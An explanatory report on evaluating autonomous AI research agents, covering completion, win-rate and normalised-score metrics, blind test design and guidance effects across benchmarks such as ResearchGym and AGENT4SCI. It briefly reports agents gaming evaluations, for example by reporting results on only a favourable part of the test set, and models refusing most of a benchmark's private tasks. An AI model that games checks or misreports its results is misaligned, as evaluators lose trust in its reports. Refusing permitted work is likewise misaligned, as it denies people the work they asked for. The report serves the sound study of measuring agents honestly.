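# Evaluating autonomous AI research agents on blind test tasks: completion, wins over a baseline, and how to compare them

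## What is tested, and the three numbers usually reported

An autonomous research agent is a language model that works on a research problem without human help. It reads a description of the problem, writes and runs code, checks the output, and revises its work until it submits a result or runs out of time. The problems mostly come from machine learning and from sciences that use it, such as predicting clinical outcomes from patient records or identifying dead trees in images.

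Safety is one reason to measure how good AI research agents are. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed *MLE-bench*, a test made up of 75 past data-science competitions, as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many other benchmarks have followed, and evaluators usually report some version of the same three numbers: how often the agent delivers a scorable result, how often that result beats an existing solution, and how good the result is on average. These numbers often don't rise and fall together, and they can even rank the same agents in opposite orders.

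### One run, from the instructions to the hidden score

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a command line and files to work on, keeps some record of what it has done, and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. The model and harness together form the agent, so changing either one produces a different agent. Chan and colleagues put the same model, GPT-4o, into three harnesses, and it reached medal level in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of its attempts. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the scaffold, which is the strategy by which the model searches for solutions, from the harness that executes it. For most comparisons "harness" can cover both, since only the whole combination gets a score.

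A task is one research problem together with its data, its metric, an existing solution to beat, and limits on time and hardware. A run is one independent attempt by one agent at one task.

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents on building medical prediction models. In each run, the agent receives a written description of the outcome to predict, the metric and the rules. It also gets training data with each patient's outcome, the same kind of data for the test patients without the outcomes, a file of placeholder predictions in the right format, and a small program that checks the format. The instructions, data description, rules and examples form the documentation package. The agent then has 12 hours on a virtual machine with eight processor threads, 16 GB of memory and no internet connection. It trains a model, tries it on training data it has set aside, changes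 something, and tries again. The score from such a trial is a validation score, the general term for any score that an agent may look at while it works.

When the time is up, Zhou and colleagues take one prediction file from the run, using a rule they set for each agent, and check its format. If the file passes, they calculate the hidden test score outside the agent's machine by comparing the predictions with outcomes the agent never saw. If the file is missing, unreadable or malformed, the run is invalid and has no score.

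Validation scores sometimes come from the evaluators' grader rather than the agent's own trials. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine-learning tasks, the agent may submit as often as it likes, and after each submission it sees the grader's validation score and the time it has left. MLE-bench also has a checking server, but it only reports whether a submission is valid.

Evaluations keep a separate hidden score because an agent that can see its score and has many hours to work will push that score up. Some of the gain is real, but some comes from choosing whatever happened to work on the visible cases, which can happen without any dishonesty. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering and scientific-computing tasks, all eleven models would have scored higher on the visible cases than they did on the hidden ones. Bespoke Labs describe a single run in which the model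 Claude Fable 5.1 tries to speed up text generation on ordinary processors. They plot the submission with the best validation score so far, so the validation curve can never fall, but the hidden test score of those same submissions falls at one point.

A blind test scores an agent on something it could not see before or during the run, usually data or answers, though it can also be a method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes the code from five highly rated 2025 conference papers and removes the method each paper proposed. The datasets, evaluation scripts and older methods stay in place, and the agent has to come up with a new method of its own. The agent can run the grading script at any time, so ResearchGym hides the method but not the score. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a set of 48 computer-science tasks, also removes a paper's contribution, but it keeps the final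 test suite private and shows the agent only a score on a development suite.

### Three formulas

The baseline is the existing solution that a run must beat to count as a win. The reference solution is a stronger known result, usually the published best or an expert's, and marks the upper end of the scale. In ResearchGym, the baseline is the strongest of the older methods that come with the code, and the reference solution is the method from the paper on which the task is based. On the benchmark's reinforcement-learning task, scored by the average return that a trained program collects, the baseline scores 3,395 and the reference solution 4,102.

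Garikaparthi and colleagues define all three of the usual numbers. The completion rate measures whether the agent delivers:

$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{sub-tasks with a valid result}}{\text{all sub-tasks}}$$

A sub-task is typically the same method tried on another dataset or in another setting. ResearchGym has 39 sub-tasks across its five tasks, and each task has one primary sub-task that the agent should prioritize. Where a benchmark has no sub-tasks, completion is the number of valid runs divided by the total number of runs.

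The baseline-surpassing rate, or win rate for short, measures whether the agent advances on what already exists. ResearchGym's name for it is the improvement rate:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{runs that beat the baseline}}{\text{all runs}}$$

The win rate counts only the primary sub-task and compares the agent's result with the strongest baseline. Its denominator includes runs that crashed or handed in nothing, so an agent cannot raise its win rate by failing to deliver on the hard tasks.

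The normalised score measures how far the agent got:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score}}{\text{reference solution's score}}$$

A value of 1 means that the agent matched the published result. Raw scores need some conversion of this kind before they can be averaged, because they come in different units. The reference solution's score is in the thousands on the reinforcement-learning task and below 1 on a task about explaining time-series predictions. The agent's best reinforcement-learning run reached a return of 1,407, compared with 4,102 for the reference solution, which gives 1,407 / 4,102 = 0.34.

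An agent can get high values on two of the three numbers without doing any research. Suppose it reruns the supplied baseline code on every sub-task and submits the output. Its completion rate would be 100% and its win rate would be zero. Its normalised score, calculated from the baseline and reference figures in ResearchGym, would average about 0.95.

In real evaluations, agents also often complete tasks without doing them well. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats running code, correct results and better performance as separate targets. It cites an agent tested on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The agent's programs ran properly in 92.2% of cases but solved the task in only 32.4%, even though the evaluators kept the best of three attempts. On MLE-bench, the strongest agent of 2024 made a valid submission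 in 82.8% of its attempts and reached medal level in 16.9%.

### The puzzle in ResearchGym's figures

Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent three times on each of their five tasks, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. It beat the baseline in 1 of the 15 runs (6.7%), and its mean normalised score was 0.39.

Each of these figures gives a different impression of the agent. From the first alone, a reader might conclude that it rarely finishes its work, and from the second, that it finishes but almost never improves on anything. A reader who saw only the score of 0.39 might think the agent was a middling researcher that gets two-fifths of the way to the published result. The breakdown by task shows why these impressions differ.

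| ResearchGym task | Runs with a valid primary result | Sub-tasks completed | Runs above the baseline | Mean normalised score | Best of 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 3 of 3 | 16.7% | 0 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Materials-science tokenization | 1 of 3 | 27.8% | 0 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Image–text retrieval | 2 of 3 | 26.2% | 0 of 3 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Time-series explanation | 3 of 3 | 28.6% | 1 of 3 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
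| Reinforcement learning | 3 of 3 | 33.3% | 0 of 3 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| All tasks | 12 of 15 | 26.5% | 1 of 15 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The 26.5% completion rate covers all sub-tasks, while the win rate and the normalised score cover only the primary ones. The agent delivered a valid result in 12 of 15 runs on the primary sub-tasks, so its completion rate is 26.5% or 80% depending on which sub-tasks are counted. Failed runs also lower the mean score. On the tokenization task, only one of three runs produced a score, 0.49, and the published mean is a third of that, which is what counting the two failures as zeros would give.

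Completing more sub-tasks does not necessarily mean producing better results. The agent completed the largest share of sub-tasks in reinforcement learning, where its normalised score was lowest. A high normalised score can also fall short of the baseline. The best image–text retrieval run reached 0.96, which looks close to expert level, but the supplied baseline scores about 0.98 on the same scale.

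In the one win, the run scored 0.589 on one of the time-series task's two metrics, compared with 0.463 for the method in the original paper, an ICML spotlight. On the other metric, it scored 0.525, below even the baseline's 0.573. Reporting only the best of three runs on each task, a practice called best-of-k, would show this win and raise the mean from 0.39 to 0.76. Garikaparthi and colleagues report both means and describe the difference as a gap between capability and reliability.

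GPT-5 belongs to an earlier generation of models, so these figures don't show what agents could do at the end of 2026. They are useful because they are public in full, task by task, including the failures. For a sense of the change since then, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks in FrontierCS 2. The tasks differ, so the two results do not form a trend line, but the bar in FrontierCS 2 is the original authors' code, which is equivalent to ResearchGym's reference solution, not its baseline.

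### Seven benchmarks

Besides ResearchGym, Auto-MD-bench, AutoResearchExam, AIRS-Bench and MLE-bench, this report covers AGENT4SCI and REE. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AGENT4SCI, in which the agent starts from the best published model on a scientific benchmark and tries to improve it. REE is a set of 100 scientific programming tasks. Each run begins with a working program, which the agent may edit or replace, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026).

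Evaluations define success in quite different ways. In AIRS-Bench, the agent gets no baseline code, and its result is compared with the best published one. Lupidi and colleagues found that agents exceeded the published result on four tasks and fell short on sixteen. AGENT4SCI uses nearly the same threshold but gives the agent the code that reached it, so the baseline is also the reference solution. In REE, a run wins only if it scores higher than an expert's solution to the task. MLE-bench takes its tasks from Kaggle competitions and uses Kaggle's medal thresholds. In a contest with a thousand teams or more, a bronze medal means finishing in the top 10%. Zhou and colleagues compare their agents with simple standard models that they trained at fixed settings, which are much easier to beat.

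AutoResearchExam has no single line to cross. Bespoke Labs convert each raw score into a reward, with 0 for a trivial baseline and typically 0.5 for a strong reference solution. Their headline figure is the average hidden-test reward over the whole 24 hours, with each reward weighted by how long it stood:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\Delta t_i}{T}$$

Here $r_i$ is the hidden-test reward during interval $i$, $\Delta t_i$ is the length of that interval and $T$ is the total time. An agent that finds a good solution in the second hour therefore scores higher than one that finds the same solution in the twentieth.

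Unlike the others, AGENT4SCI has a second agent score the research agent's work. Zhong and colleagues first gave agents the original research code unchanged, but on 5 of 12 tasks the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set. In the final design, the research agent never touches the test set, and a third agent checks the record of the run for misconduct. If a run leaves no model that the second agent can score, the evaluators repeat the whole run, so AGENT4SCI's results cannot show how often agents fail to produce one.

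| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Hidden from the agent | What the agent starts from | Limits per run | Runs per task | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | Feb 2026 | 5 (39 sub-tasks) | The paper's method; test scores are visible | Data, evaluation scripts and baseline code | 12 h, $10, one A100 GPU (24 h and $20 for Claude Code and Codex) | 3 for GPT-5 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex |
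| AIRS-Bench | Feb 2026 | 20 | Test answers | Description and data, no baseline code | 24 h, one H200 GPU | Several | GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and 120b, CWM, Devstral |
| Auto-MD-bench | Oct 2026 | 15 | Test outcomes and test scores | Description, training data, placeholder predictions, format checker | 12 h, eight CPU threads | 3 | Qwen3.8 Flash in four agents |
| AGENT4SCI | Oct 2026 | 25, from 20 benchmarks | Test set and test scores | Working code of the best published model | 12 h, eight H200 GPUs | – | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
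| AutoResearchExam | Sept 2026 | 29 | Test data and test scores; validation scores are visible | Task, workspace and research protocol | 24 h | – | Nine, among them Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| REE | Late 2026 | 100 | Test cases | A working program and development data | Up to 12 h | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.7 |
| MLE-bench | Oct 2024 | 75 | Test answers and test scores | Competition description and data | 24 h, one A10 GPU | 3 (16 and 36 for two agents) | o1-preview, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |

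A dash means that the description of the experimental set-up gives no number of runs. Without that number, it is hard to judge how much a result would change on a second try, and Zhong and colleagues don't treat their averages as a ranking because long runs vary so much. The time limits are also hard to compare, because twelve hours on eight H200s, which are among the more powerful chips for training models, allow far more experiments than twelve hours on eight processor threads. However, the medical tasks in Auto-MD-bench use structured patient data and can be done with much less computing power.

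## Building test tasks whose answers the agent cannot know

A score on a hidden test measures research ability only if the agent had to do the research to get it. Language models learn from public text that may include the papers and datasets evaluators turn into tasks, a problem researchers call contamination. During the run, an agent can also look up the answer if it has web access, or infer it from a file the evaluators forgot to delete.

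Evaluators can hide the test answers, the method that solved the problem, or the identity and conclusions of the paper behind the task. If nobody has published the work, they can hide the entire problem. Most benchmarks combine several of these approaches.

| What the evaluators hide | What this prevents | What it costs | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers | Copying the answers or training on them | Little: a private file and a separate grader | Public copies of the data, inputs that give the answer away, repeated scoring |
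| The method | Rerunning the known solution | Cleaning each code repository by hand | Training data, web search, leftover settings and file names, hints in the instructions |
| The paper's identity and conclusions | Looking up the paper, or steering the analysis towards its result | Context that the agent may need to understand the data | Training data, or a dataset distinctive enough for the model to recognise |
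| The whole problem | Recall and web search | New experiments, few tasks, no outside inspection | Later publication of the results |

### Deciding which files the agent may see

Test answers often survive elsewhere in the data after the answer column is deleted. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) built 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals and kept only the files from each paper that an agent would need to understand the task, whichever method it used. The agent therefore gets raw inputs and any data preparation that every method shares. The benchmark leaves out the original authors' own preprocessing and intermediate results because they could reveal the method or part of the answer. The correct answers and the scoring program are on a separate service that the agent can query but not read.

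Each task package then went through 36 automated checks, including a full run of a simple solver. Wang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the tasks and found problems the checks had missed: leaked answers, distorted task definitions, and metrics that did not distinguish shortcuts from real solutions. Next, they gave two agents both the package and the original paper, told them to reproduce the paper's method, and checked whether the package was at fault when an agent failed. This second audit alone removed 45 tasks and led to small repairs in 17 others. Of the about 160 packages that had passed construction, 90 made it into the benchmark.

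A few tasks still leak information because their inputs are so closely tied to the answers that an agent might read part of the result from them instead of computing it. The source data are also public, so Wang and colleagues switched off web search for all agents.

### Removing the method: ResearchGym

ResearchGym's tasks come from papers with public code, which makes the method much harder to hide. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that had received special recognition at four machine-learning conferences in 2025. GPT-5 filled in a form for each paper, recording details such as whether the evaluation was objective, whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. The researchers checked 100 of these forms by hand. Automatic filters reduced the pool to 90 papers, and people chose the final five. They rejected one otherwise suitable paper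 because its main results were speed and memory use on a particular small device, which can't be compared fairly with results from a different chip.

They also chose papers too recent to be in the model's training data. GPT-5's training data ended on 30 September 2024, and the conferences released their proceedings after January 2025. The margin was small, because two of the five papers had appeared as preprints in October 2024. Any model trained on text from 2025 may have all five papers in its training data, so the same tasks are a weaker test of an agent at the end of 2026.

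Garikaparthi and colleagues next had to remove each paper's method from its code, where it was rarely confined to one function. They found its settings in configuration files that the baselines also used, and option names that revealed the approach. Two of them compared versions of the code and decided each case by hand. For the image–text retrieval task, they removed code branches that belonged to the method, changed default settings and cut the paper's new loss functions. They had hoped to use language models for this work, but the models did it poorly.

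After the cleaning, they put the withheld method back and ran it, and the scores came close to the published ones. This confirms that the data, software and evaluation scripts in the package are good enough to reach the reference solution. Without this check, a low score could mean either that the agent failed or that the package was broken.

The agents could search the web, so the researchers added a date filter and blocked 160 addresses. Of these, 57 were on the preprint server arXiv, 31 were mirrors or archives and 21 were official proceedings. The rest were code repositories, academic search sites and project pages. The paper gives two dates for the filter, October 2024 in the main text and 31 December 2024 in the appendix. With the later date, the filter would have let both October preprints through, and only the address list would have blocked them. Claude Code could block addresses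 but not filter by date, so in those runs an agent could have found a later paper describing the method at an unblocked address.

The instructions can also leak part of the answer. In the continual-learning task, a model has to learn new categories of images without forgetting earlier ones. The withheld method is a variation on LoRA, a standard way of adapting a large model by training a small add-on. Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the ordinary LoRA code because a baseline needed it, and acknowledged that it might push agents toward LoRA. The task description went further and gave away the general approach by advising the agent to use "LoRa based or inspired techniques". In more than 20 runs, every method the agents proposed combined LoRA with a penalty for changing important parameters. None of the three main runs found the paper's central idea, separating the size of each update from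 its direction, so that idea apparently did not leak.

A leaked idea helps some agents more than others. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a short description of the withheld method, its continual-learning run reached 78.5% accuracy, below both its best run without the hint (80.4%) and the baseline (86.75%). GPT-5 interpreted the idea correctly but could not implement it well enough.

In a similar test with a newer model, Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier AutoResearchExam runs into one sentence and gave it to Claude Opus 5 at the start of a run limited to 200 turns. Across 22 tasks, the hint raised the model's average hidden-test reward from 0.441 to 0.547. A full-length run without the hint reached 0.592, so the hint produced about 70% of the gain that came from the longer run. These hints came from agents' own experiments rather than published papers, but the results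 suggest that a stray clue matters more as agents get better at using it.

### Hiding the paper and its conclusions: TruthInsightBench

ResearchGym tells the agent which metric to improve. In many sciences the harder part is deciding what the data show, and a task that names the expected finding gives most of this away. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) consists of 40 tasks from peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and 2024. The agent receives a neutral research goal and a fixed dataset, and has to work out for itself which claims the data support. The builders follow six steps and audit each one:

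1. They choose a real research question that the available data can answer.
2. They reproduce the study's main results using only the data that the agent will receive.
3. They check that the data include the repeats, controls and varied conditions needed to test a claim and rule out other explanations.
4. They remove the conclusions, the expected values and the original authors' route of analysis, but keep the meaning of the data and the neutral goal.
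5. They review the finished task scientifically, including whether the data still make sense and whether the hidden material is properly separated.
6. They freeze the agent's files and the evaluators' reference material, so that every agent gets an identical task.

For the second step, the builders have to reproduce at least two main results. They then repeat each analysis once with a different sample, once with a different method and once with a different definition of the measurement. Including the two original reproductions, this makes eight checks per task and 320 in total. The checks serve the same purpose as putting the method back in ResearchGym, because it would be unfair to expect an agent to find a result that the builders cannot find in the data.

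The fifth step guards against hiding too much. Suppose the evaluators rename a column from "blood pressure after treatment, mmHg" to "variable 7". The agent can no longer search for the study by its column names, but it also cannot tell what it is analysing. Similarly, if it doesn't know which rows are repeated measurements of one patient, it may count ten readings from one person as ten people. The reviewers therefore confirm that the agent can still tell what each variable means, what the experimental conditions were and which observations are independent.

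When the conclusion is left open, there is no single correct answer to compare with, so a language model judges each of the agent's claims on 29 points, most of which concern the quality of the evidence. Agreement with the study's hidden findings can add at most 10 out of 100 to the score. This rewards a sound discovery that is not in the original study, but unlike test-set accuracy, the score depends on the judge.

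The builders claim only that their blinding keeps answers out of the task materials. They accept that a model may have read the original study during training, which is quite likely for any recent model because the studies go back to 2018.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, looked for signs of how often this happens. In their benchmark, the agent reads the set-up of a group of laboratory experiments and ranks them by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The 100 public tasks come from published papers, and the experiments in each task have anonymous labels and appear in random order. Submitting the experiments in the order shown scores only 0.03, so that order reveals almost nothing about the correct ranking.

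Agents could use the web, but the rules prohibited using the source study's results, and agents had to disclose any results they remembered. They disclosed remembered results in 42% of the 1,155 scored runs, but only 42 runs identified the source study. A scan of all 1,300 runs found 110 in which a search or download returned material identifying the source. After adjustment for task difficulty, these runs scored 0.053 higher than other runs by the same agents (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.112), but the difference was not significant in a second statistical test. The leak was therefore probably small, though this method cannot detect an agent that remembers a result without disclosing it.

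### Using experiments that nobody has published

The surest way to keep an agent from knowing the answer is to use results that have never been public. Tu and colleagues worked with laboratories to create 16 private tasks, which together contain 260 experiments from four unpublished series. Eight tasks concern nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to the coronavirus spike protein, three concern conditions for chemical reactions, two concern battery electrolytes, and three concern variants of the antibody magrolimab. In one electrolyte task, the agent receives the names and structures of ten solvents and the amount of salt dissolved in each, and ranks the solutions by how well they conduct electricity.

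The agents cannot recall these results or find them through a web search, yet twelve of the thirteen still did significantly better than random rankings. Some answers are easier to guess than others, even when they are equally secret. General chemical knowledge was enough for the conductivity task, where all thirteen agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95, but it was nearly useless for the range of voltages that the electrolytes can withstand, where scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07.

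The main drawback is that laboratory work is expensive, so there are few tasks and the averages are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort averaged 0.43 on the public tasks and 0.30 on the private ones, while Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.22 and 0.39. The private tasks cover different experiments, and the 95% intervals for the private averages are 0.06 to 0.53 for Astra and 0.25 to 0.53 for Qwen, so Astra's lower private average does not show that it had been relying on published answers. Tu and colleagues found no reliable difference between any two agents on these tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were even harder to compare, because they refused most of the tasks and had scores on only three and two of them, respectively.

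Outsiders also have to trust the evaluators about tasks they cannot inspect. If the evaluators publish the results so that others can check them, future models could learn the answers.

### Keeping tuning tasks separate from test tasks

Developers can fit an agent to the test tasks even if the agent never sees the answers. If a developer tries five sets of instructions on those tasks and keeps the one with the highest hidden score, that score no longer shows how well the agent would do on new tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues avoided this by preparing three extra tasks, which they used to settle the prompts, the time limits and the point at which the agent has to summarise its work so far. They kept the five test tasks for the evaluation.

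The risk is greater when software does the tuning. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. The second agent worked with public scores, while the system used a private score on held-out data to decide whether to keep each rewrite. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

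The research agent never saw the private scores, so it could not tune its solutions to them. But 99 proposals had been compared on those scores, so the winning score was no longer an independent measure of the winner. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the result on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version did better than the starting version on all four, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. On two of them, though, an earlier version did better than the final one, which the selection score alone would not have shown.

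Choosing test tasks by a model's performance can cause a related bias. Tu and colleagues selected 71 of their 100 public tasks partly by difficulty, which they judged mainly from trial runs of GPT-6 Astra. They then ranked Astra against other models on the same tasks. If they removed tasks that were easy for Astra, they may have lowered its score more than the other models' scores. They did not use any model's scores to choose the private experiments.

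### How repeated scoring gives the answers away

A grader that reports an exact test score after every submission, as NatureBench's does, leaks a little information about the test set each time. Wang and colleagues reviewed the tasks most at risk and concluded that frequent submissions were nearly always legitimate attempts to improve, and that their check for cheating caught the rare exceptions. But repeated honest attempts also raise the best score by luck, which a check for cheating will not detect.

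Suppose an agent makes 100 candidate programs that are all equally good. Each would classify 80% of all possible cases correctly, and their errors are independent. The test set has 1,000 items. By chance, some candidates will do a little better on these particular items and some a little worse. The typical size of this deviation is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

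This is about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score will therefore be around

$$0.80 + 2.51 \times 0.0126 \approx 0.832$$

The agent submits this candidate and reports 83.2%, although the candidate's true accuracy is still 80%. The reported score is about 3 points too high even without any cheating.

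Such an error can easily turn a loss into a win. If the baseline scores 82%, a single candidate has about a 5% chance of appearing to beat it, but the chance that at least one of 100 candidates will is over 99%.

The size of the error depends mostly on the number of test items. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, it falls to about 1 point. The number of candidates matters less. Ten candidates would already inflate the best score by 1.9 points, and 1,000 would inflate it by 4.1.

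With real candidates, the inflation can be smaller or larger than in this example. An agent usually makes small changes to the same program, so its candidates tend to fail on the same items. If the correlation between their errors were 0.75, the inflation would be half as large. Some candidates will also be truly better than others, so part of the gain will be real. But an agent that studies each score before designing the next candidate can combine changes that happened to work on the test items, which can inflate the score further.

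### What the gap between validation and hidden scores shows

AutoResearchExam shows the agent only validation scores, so the agent can't use feedback to overfit the hidden tests. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, Bespoke Labs also scores it on the hidden tests but doesn't show the agent the result. The agent also has no internet access. Luck may still help a submission reach the top of the validation ranking, but the hidden tests don't affect which submission is chosen.

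To compare the two kinds of score, Bespoke Labs calculate AUARC, their time-weighted average reward, once from the validation scores and once from the hidden ones. They average each over all tasks, and call the results $V$ and $T$:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{V - T}{\max(|V|, |T|)}$$

If a model averages 0.60 on validation and 0.54 on the hidden tests, the gap is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, meaning the model scores 10% lower on the hidden tests than on validation.

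A gap shows that the validation score overstates performance on the hidden tests. Bespoke Labs point out that it does not by itself prove overfitting, which here means tuning a solution so closely to the validation cases that it does worse on others. The hidden cases may be harder. Choosing the candidate with the best validation score is also enough to produce a gap. In the example with 100 equal candidates, a validation score of 83.2% and a hidden score of 80% would give a gap of about 0.04, even though the agent had made nothing worse.

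A gap of zero doesn't prove that the research is good either. Easier hidden cases can cancel the effect of overfitting, and a positive gap on one task can offset a negative gap on another. If the validation and hidden cases share a flaw, a solution that exploits it will score well on both.

Evaluators can learn more by applying the formula to individual submissions. Suppose the agent's first submission, made before it received any feedback, scores 0.50 on validation and 0.45 on the hidden tests. The gap is already 0.10, so the hidden cases are probably harder. If the final submission scores 0.60 and 0.54, the gap is still 0.10 and there is no sign that the feedback caused overfitting. If it scores 0.60 and 0.48, the gap has doubled to 0.20, and overfitting or lucky selection is a much more likely explanation.

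## Giving every agent the same documentation, tools and budget

Even when tests are well hidden, an agent with clearer instructions, a better tool or more time than another may score higher without being the better researcher. Evaluators therefore write one documentation package for each task, give it to every agent and set the same limits for all, though identical text and limits can still favour one agent.

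### What the package should contain

Lupidi and colleagues have published the complete package for one AIRS-Bench task, which is a good example to follow. The task uses SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Philip sorts 290 bananas into 2 groups, and the solver must find the size of each group. The agent must build a program that answers 300 test problems.

| Part of the package | What it contains in the SVAMP task |
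|---|---|
| Problem | Read a short story and a question, and predict the number that answers it |
| Data dictionary | The name, type and meaning of seven columns, an example row, and a list of the columns missing from the test data |
| Metric and scoring code | Accuracy, with the full scoring program |
| Submission format | A file with one column, headed "Answer", and 300 rows in the original order |
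| Rules | Develop on the training data; the labelled test data are off limits |
| Limits | 24 hours on one H200 GPU, with a shorter limit for each solution |
| Software and models | Library versions, and a store of pretrained models that the agent may use |

The description file covers the problem, the data, the metric and the submission format. Most other details come from the harness's own prompt, so they are more likely to differ between agents.

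The scoring code is worth including because a metric's name leaves out details. SVAMP's scoring program cuts off decimals before it compares two numbers, a step missing from the written description, so a prediction of 145.9 counts as 145.

The available models also affect how to read the scores. SVAMP's best published result, 94.2% accuracy, came from GPT-4 with a special prompting technique. The agents could not download GPT-4, and the newest model in the local store dated from 2021, although they could try to download other models. Their average normalised score on this task was 0.01, and the models available to them may explain part of the gap from the published result.

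A published code repository is no substitute for a package. Zhong and colleagues found that official scientific repositories often lacked a clear metric, fixed data splits or complete scripts. They argue that these gaps made it easier for agents to game the evaluation in their pilot study. To prepare AGENT4SCI, they had to add training pipelines to three benchmarks and set aside validation data for two others.

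### Choosing what to reveal

Evaluators disagree about whether the agent should see the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues give the agent the baseline code, the baseline scores, and a results table with a blank space for its own method. Lupidi and colleagues provide no baseline code and withhold the best published score and the method behind it.

An agent given the baseline score can check its set-up by reproducing that score, and can measure how far its own results fall short of it. But it may also stop as soon as it passes the baseline, or keep trying small variations until one happens to pass.

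Baseline code saves the agent hours of preparation and makes a valid result easy to produce, but it can narrow the range of methods the agent tries. In ResearchGym's time-series task, four of the five methods that agents proposed were variations on Integrated Gradients, a standard way to measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents tended to settle on one approach early, often influenced by the supplied baselines.

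Evaluators can provide the baseline code or withhold it. Either choice is fair if every agent gets the same files, but they test different abilities. Agents with the code have to improve on existing work, while those without it also have to build a working solution from scratch. Win rates from the two set-ups therefore can't be compared with each other.

Evaluators can also name a promising method for the agent to use, but several experiments suggest that this helps only if the agent can implement it.

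### How much guidance changes the scores

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 60 scientific tasks at four levels of guidance, with the same data, required outputs and scoring. In one task, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional pattern will develop. The highest level of guidance gives the governing equation and a detailed procedure for solving it. The next gives only the general type of equation and some suitable kinds of solver. The third gives just the goal and the data, and the fourth adds distractions, including misleading suggestions and chatter about sports.

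The average score across 18 combinations of model and harness was 50.91 with the full procedure, 29.10 with only the method, and 26.62 with neither. The distractions made almost no difference (26.99). Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average by nearly 22 points, and removing the method as well lowered it by only another 2.5. Most of these agents gained little from the method without the detailed procedure.

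The amount of guidance also changed how the best agents compared. With the full procedure, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at its "ultra" reasoning setting, nearly tied, scoring 72.29 and 71.78. With only the goal and data, GPT-5.6 Sol led by about 11 points, scoring 51.60 to Opus 5's 40.70. The Opus figures are less certain because they come from a single pass through the benchmark.

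Hints gave mixed results in ResearchGym. In continual learning, GPT-5 did not beat the baseline even with a short description of the withheld method. In reinforcement learning, the agent correctly planned to train a generator of artificial practice data, but the generator never produced any, and the run reached an average return of 71, compared with 4,102 for the reference solution. The hinted run on the time-series task had no valid primary result. The hint may have helped on materials-science tokenization, where the normalised score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for the best run without a hint. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one, but they made only one hinted run per task, and none of the five beat the baseline.

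Advice on how to work can make a larger difference. Zhong and colleagues wrote three short documents, called skills, for the agents in AGENT4SCI. The first is an instruction to review the literature and adopt the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who despises routine tuning. The second is advice on running experiments efficiently. The third is an hourly checklist with questions such as whether a domain expert would find the current experiment interesting. With these skills, the average improvement over the published baseline roughly doubled for both agents tested, from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex with GPT-5.4.

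| Benchmark | Added guidance | Agent or model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Bench | Method only | Average of 18 agents | 26.62 | 29.10 |
| ASI-Bench | Full procedure | Average of 18 agents | 26.62 | 50.91 |
| ResearchGym | Idea behind the withheld method | GPT-5 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| AGENT4SCI | Three skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| AGENT4SCI | Three skills | Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 8.1% |
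| AutoResearchExam | One-sentence hint | Claude Opus 5 | 0.441 | 0.547 |
| AutoResearchExam | One-sentence hint | Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

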